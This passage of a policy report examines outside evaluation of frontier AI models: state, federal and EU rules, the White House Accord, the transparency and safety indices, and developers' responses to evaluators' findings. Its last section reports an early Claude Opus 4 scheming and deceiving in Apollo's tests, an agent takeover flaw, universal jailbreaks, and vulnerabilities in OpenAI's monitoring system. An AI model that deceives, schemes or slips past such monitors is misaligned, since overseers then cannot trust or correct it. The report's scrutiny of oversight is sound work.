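California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use outside evaluators. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The maximum penalty is $1 million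 per violation.

Two other Californian bills concern evaluators. As first drafted, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Validation can help developers choose a competent auditor but doesn't require them to hire one.

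New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to disclose their safety practices. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

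Illinois has gone further with SB 315. It was the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance with its frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the law. This may have made it more practical, but it also means that two of the companies facing audits helped decide what the audits would cover.

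### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose Larch's developer plans to release a new version on 1 March 2027 in the EU and all three states. The developer used 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train it, earns $20 billion a year, and has signed the EU's Code. The new version is much better at hacking than the last one but no more dangerous in any other way.

The Code requires an independent evaluation of Larch's hacking ability. The exception for similarly safe models may cover the other three risks, if the developer can support the comparison. To find an evaluator, the developer might keep a public call open for 20 business days, as the Code suggests, and then allow another 20 for testing. Together these take eight weeks, so the developer would have to start by 4 January, or earlier to leave time to fix what the evaluator found.

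| Place | Outside check needed before release | Outside check needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU, having signed the Code | Independent evaluation of hacking ability | Free access for suitable outside researchers |
| EU, without signing | None specified, but the developer must show that its own testing is adequate | None specified, though the Commission may evaluate the model |
| California | None, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | None |
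| New York | None | None |
| Illinois | None | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |

The developer could therefore sell Larch in all three states without any outsider having tested it. Even the Illinois audit won't test the model, and it will start at least ten months after the release. The EU's maximum fine, at 3 per cent of turnover, would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

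### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

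The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test. Each company can choose its own auditor and design the controls the auditor will check. If Larch's developer chose to monitor only a tenth of its agents, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring worked as intended.

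The government has since added deadlines. On 3 December, it met the companies and announced that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The public will soon be able to see whether each company has met the first deadline, but the quality of the audits will be harder to judge because the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

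The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If the standards were set by law, the companies would have less need to agree on them among themselves.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size.

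A "large" developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year, an independent auditor would have to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would get access to relevant staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could require it to read the records on the premises. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. It could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

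Vague promises can make it easier for a company to pass an audit against its own framework. The bill would partly address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years would also need a continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the department. The assessor would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first.

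The developer would still hire the assessor, but the risk of losing its licence could counteract the assessor's wish to please its client. The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This rule could also encourage assessors to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

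The definition of acceptable risk is the weakest part of the bill. A developer's measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An assessor would therefore have to estimate the benefits of a model that may not yet be on sale and the probability of a disaster that has never happened. METR gave no probability for a rogue deployment even after studying four companies, so an assessor could rarely make this comparison precisely.

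The bill is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors may also disagree over changes to it. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas that include outside audits. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not endorsed her changes, which also include audits of AI systems that help to build new models.

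Some members of Congress want the government to test models itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would bar the most powerful developers from releasing a model until they had submitted it to the Department of Energy for testing. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but Trump will still be able to veto bills.

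### Duty or choice

Supporters of legal duties argue that the public shouldn't have to take developers' safety claims on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, addresses the worry about small companies in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. He says the bill covers only the handful of developers building the most powerful models and spares start-ups needless paperwork.

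The figures support him. The smallest developer covered by the yearly audit would have spent an average of about $333 million a year on AI. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost at least $1 million, and $1 million is about 0.3 per cent of that spending. Staff time and any delay to a release could cost more than the audit.

One argument for voluntary testing is that a developer may tell a partner about a problem that it would hide from a regulator. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, wants companies to talk candidly to the government so that it stays informed without holding back their work, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). But his task force is also considering mandatory incident reports, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

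The technology industry mainly objects to inconsistent or excessive rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has warned that restrictions out of proportion to the risk could face legal challenges. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

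A stronger argument against legislation is that a badly drafted law can fail to cover the danger that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

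That is a good reason to leave the choice of tests to evaluators and to revise legal definitions often, but a much weaker reason to leave access voluntary, because an evaluator needs the model and the relevant records whichever test it runs. Under the current American agreements, a developer can withhold both.

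## How open have developers been, and what have they done with the findings?

The law still leaves developers to decide much of what outsiders test and what the public learns about it. Two indices compare developers' choices. One counts what they disclose, and the other grades their safety practices. Neither has an indicator for what a developer did after an evaluator reported a problem, so evidence on that has to come from individual cases.

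### Two ways of keeping score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition of an index that began in 2023. This edition scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own practices. For another six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the scores by an average of 9.7 points.

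Two of the indicators measure whether a company names the outsiders who tested its model before release and those it contracted to evaluate risks. Others cover bug bounties, procedures for reporting flaws and legal protection for researchers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies by judgement rather than points. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents and a 35-question survey, which was answered by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Seven outside specialists then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averaged the domains.

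Three of the six indicators for risk assessment concern outsiders: independent review of the company's own safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bounties. For external testing, the reviewers consider who the evaluators are, how independent they are of the company, what access they had, and whether they could choose their own methods and publish freely.

| Developer | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
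|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 (C) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D−) | F |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 (F) | F |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 (F) | D− |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 (D−) | F |

DeepSeek does slightly better than Meta on transparency but much worse on safety. It discloses a fair amount about how it built its model, including the computing hardware, but there is no public record of outsiders testing the model at its invitation. IBM scored 95, the highest in the transparency index's history. IBM estimated that one of its Granite 3 models cost $10 million to build, so it had much less to hide from competitors than a company spending billions.

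The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, and some direct evidence supports this. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the 17-point fall is a poor measure of the change, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and many of the others became stricter. The number of companies submitting their own reports also fell from 14 to 7, and companies that do so tend to score much higher.

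### One set of tests, two scores

Suppose the developer of the invented model Larch and a rival each hire the same three evaluators for three weeks and give them a helpful-only version of its model. Larch's developer names the evaluators in its system card and gives the dates, the versions tested and the terms of payment. The rival writes only that "independent experts" tested its model.

The transparency index gives a point for external risk evaluation if the company discloses the parties it contracted. Larch's developer gets this point and the one for testing before release, while the rival gets neither, so identical tests produce a gap of two points. The safety index doesn't give points for single indicators, but its reviewers would have details to judge for Larch's developer and almost nothing for the rival, unless the rival revealed more in the survey.

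Google similarly missed out on credit for its outside testing in 2025. Evidence collected by the Future of Life Institute shows that Google gave at least one outside group between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI's longest testing period for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. OpenAI did provide a helpful-only model, whereas Google only switched off its filters. OpenAI also named nine groups of testers, while Google described its testers only as civil society and commercial organisations. The transparency index credited OpenAI for disclosing whom it had contracted (for an earlier model, o3), but didn't credit Google. Google could have earned the point by publishing its testers' names, without any more testing.

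Penalising a company for keeping its evaluators' names secret is reasonable, because readers can't check the skill or financial ties of an anonymous evaluator. Google has since named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google gets the point for naming evaluators in the next transparency index, that will reflect better disclosure but not necessarily better testing.

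### Weaknesses and replies

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which is its most basic weakness. In the 2025 survey, xAI said that outside evaluators had used a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks, longer than any other company reported. It didn't name the evaluators, so nobody could check the claim with them. In 2026, xAI didn't answer the survey, and its published report on Grok 4.1 gave no details of external testing.

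The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. To get more useful answers, it has asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each evaluator. OpenAI listed only METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it. This answer is also self-reported, but the evaluators OpenAI named could contradict it.

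The weighting is another weakness. In the transparency index, a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used in training as for naming the outsiders who tested its model for dangerous abilities. The safety index's six domains count equally, although one has ten indicators and three have only four. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, external testing before release would make up about 2.8 per cent of the overall score. Answering the institute's own survey would make up about 1.7 per cent, as would endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could be very open about its models and still disagree with that statement.

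The institute replies that experts should be free to emphasise what they consider most critical, though it accepts that this makes grading less consistent. This would be more convincing if it published the individual grades, because readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. The transparency index handles this better. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the project, published the score and justification for every indicator, so anyone could apply different weights. The 2025 edition also gives separate results for groups of indicators. On the five risk indicators, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 60 per cent, while Google and Meta each scored 20 per cent. A reader who cares mainly about risk would therefore rank OpenAI above Google, although Google has the higher total.

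Critics can also object that the transparency index gives credit for a disclosure regardless of its content. Larch's developer would get the same point whether it named a strict evaluator or its founder's brother. Under the paper's short definition, a company gets the safe harbour point for disclosing its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, so disclosing a policy of suing them would apparently qualify.

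Wan and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In earlier editions, a company earned a point for almost any description of what a model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". In the 2025 edition, it must list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training. Stricter definitions like this make it harder to earn points with empty answers, but the scores still don't reflect whether the disclosed facts are good or bad. That is defensible for a transparency index, provided nobody treats a high score as evidence of safety.

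The safety index can also miss relevant work because it concentrates on each company's flagship model. It recorded no mention of an independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies. METR had published such a review of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6 in May, but by then the flagship was Opus 4.7.

### The complaint of 2024, two years on

In 2024, a critic of the large developers complained that they hardly used external evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The critic at first found only one recent case of access before release, which Google had given to UK AISI, but later added that other groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. The critic also called for developers to give evaluators freedom to publish and deeper access than customers had, and to have models tested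 before their own staff started using them.

The central complaint no longer applies to the four largest American developers. By mid-2026, OpenAI had named Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and both government institutes as testers of GPT-5.5. Meta had named eight organisations for Muse Spark, and Anthropic had named UK AISI for Opus 4.7. The complaint still seems to apply to most other companies in the safety index. Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing before release, and the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

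Access has improved too, with OpenAI and Meta both providing helpful-only models. But evaluators have rarely been able to examine a closed model's internals, and most still get a few weeks or less for testing.

Developers still restrict what is published about outside evaluations. OpenAI must approve what evaluators say about pre-release tests, and both OpenAI and Google have the final say over what their system cards report about outside work. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a large improvement, but few other evaluators have similar rights.

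Companies also differ on whether they finish external testing before internal use. Meta said external tests of Muse Spark finished before most of its staff could use the model, whereas OpenAI said external tests of GPT-5.5 finished afterwards. OpenAI's newer embedded assessments are meant to cover earlier stages, so this part of the complaint may soon be out of date.

### Who reports on social harms

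While the indices and the 2024 complaint focus on what developers do, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' reporting with that of outsiders. It draws on 186 reports that developers published at model release, 183 sources of evaluation from after release, and interviews with developers. It covers harms such as bias, loss of privacy, environmental damage and poor working conditions for the people who prepare training data.

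Developers' reporting on these harms was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But outsiders can't find out where a company got its training data, what it paid data workers or how much energy it used. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

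The transparency index supports this explanation. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high overall as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model has more reason to ask how that model was made, and can switch to another supplier if it gets no answer.

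Both studies count what developers publish, so they can't show how much testing developers do in private. A developer may have tested carefully for bias and decided not to report the results. But outsiders can't use unpublished results to check the developer's claims or plan better tests.

### What changed after an external finding

Developers have often said they fixed problems that outside evaluators found, but the evaluators have rarely been able to confirm the fixes. The table separates what the evaluators established from what only the developer reports.

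| Evaluation | What the evaluators established | What only the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on an early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised against using it | Later training largely corrected the problem |
| US CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | An attacker could chain several weaknesses to take control of the agent | OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day |
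| UK AISI on GPT-5.5, 2026 | One jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request tested | OpenAI fixed it, and its own external red-teamers confirmed this |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring system, 2026 | The system had several new vulnerabilities | OpenAI patched all those affecting its production safeguards |

In an unusually blunt warning, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so much in Apollo's tests when this served its goals. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025. It linked the behaviour to a problem it had also seen, that the early version followed harmful instructions too readily. Because Anthropic already knew about that problem, it isn't clear how much Apollo's warning changed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but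 the evidence that the released version was better came mainly from its own tests.

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change its safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm that the changes worked. OpenAI's red-teamers were also from outside the company, but only OpenAI has reported their result.

Outsiders can confirm some changes more easily. After the investigators of the Hugging Face breach complained that OpenAI had given them incomplete data, OpenAI supplied many more transcripts, which the investigators could check themselves. In 2024, researchers also persuaded OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to some work on model safety, and anyone can read the revised policy. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published which of its reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and which it had declined.

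An evaluator can also correct the public record even if the developer changes nothing. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees in its survey thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR found in its review that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that the survey couldn't have supported Anthropic's claim of very low risk anyway. Readers could instead rely on METR's separate evidence that the risk was very low.

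None of these cases shows an external evaluator's finding delaying a public release. Such delays may have happened without the public knowing, since developers seldom explain their release dates and evaluators are often bound by confidentiality. The closest public example is a US Commerce Department order that, according to the Future of Life Institute, made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its release. The department cited national security, and the institute doesn't attribute the order to any evaluator's test.

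### Releases despite known limits

There are more examples of developers releasing a model when an evaluator's work was incomplete. METR had too little time with o3, Apollo had too little time with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio lacked the version of GPT-5.5 it needed. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

These releases weren't necessarily reckless. Apollo chose not to give a verdict on Opus 4.6, which doesn't mean it found the model dangerous. A developer may have good internal evidence that an evaluator hasn't seen. But in each case the developer decided alone whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable, and the public had to trust its judgement. The GPT-5.6 case is the most worrying because the jailbreaks were actual failures, and more might have remained when testing ended.

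The effect of a finding also depends on who inside the company can act on it, and even an accurate warning from an evaluator could have no effect at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and it found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

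Developers have also weakened their promises about what they would do after such a warning. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a durable alternative. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. If an evaluator finds that Larch has crossed a danger threshold, its developer may be able to release the model without breaking its promises by arguing that a rival has already released something similar.
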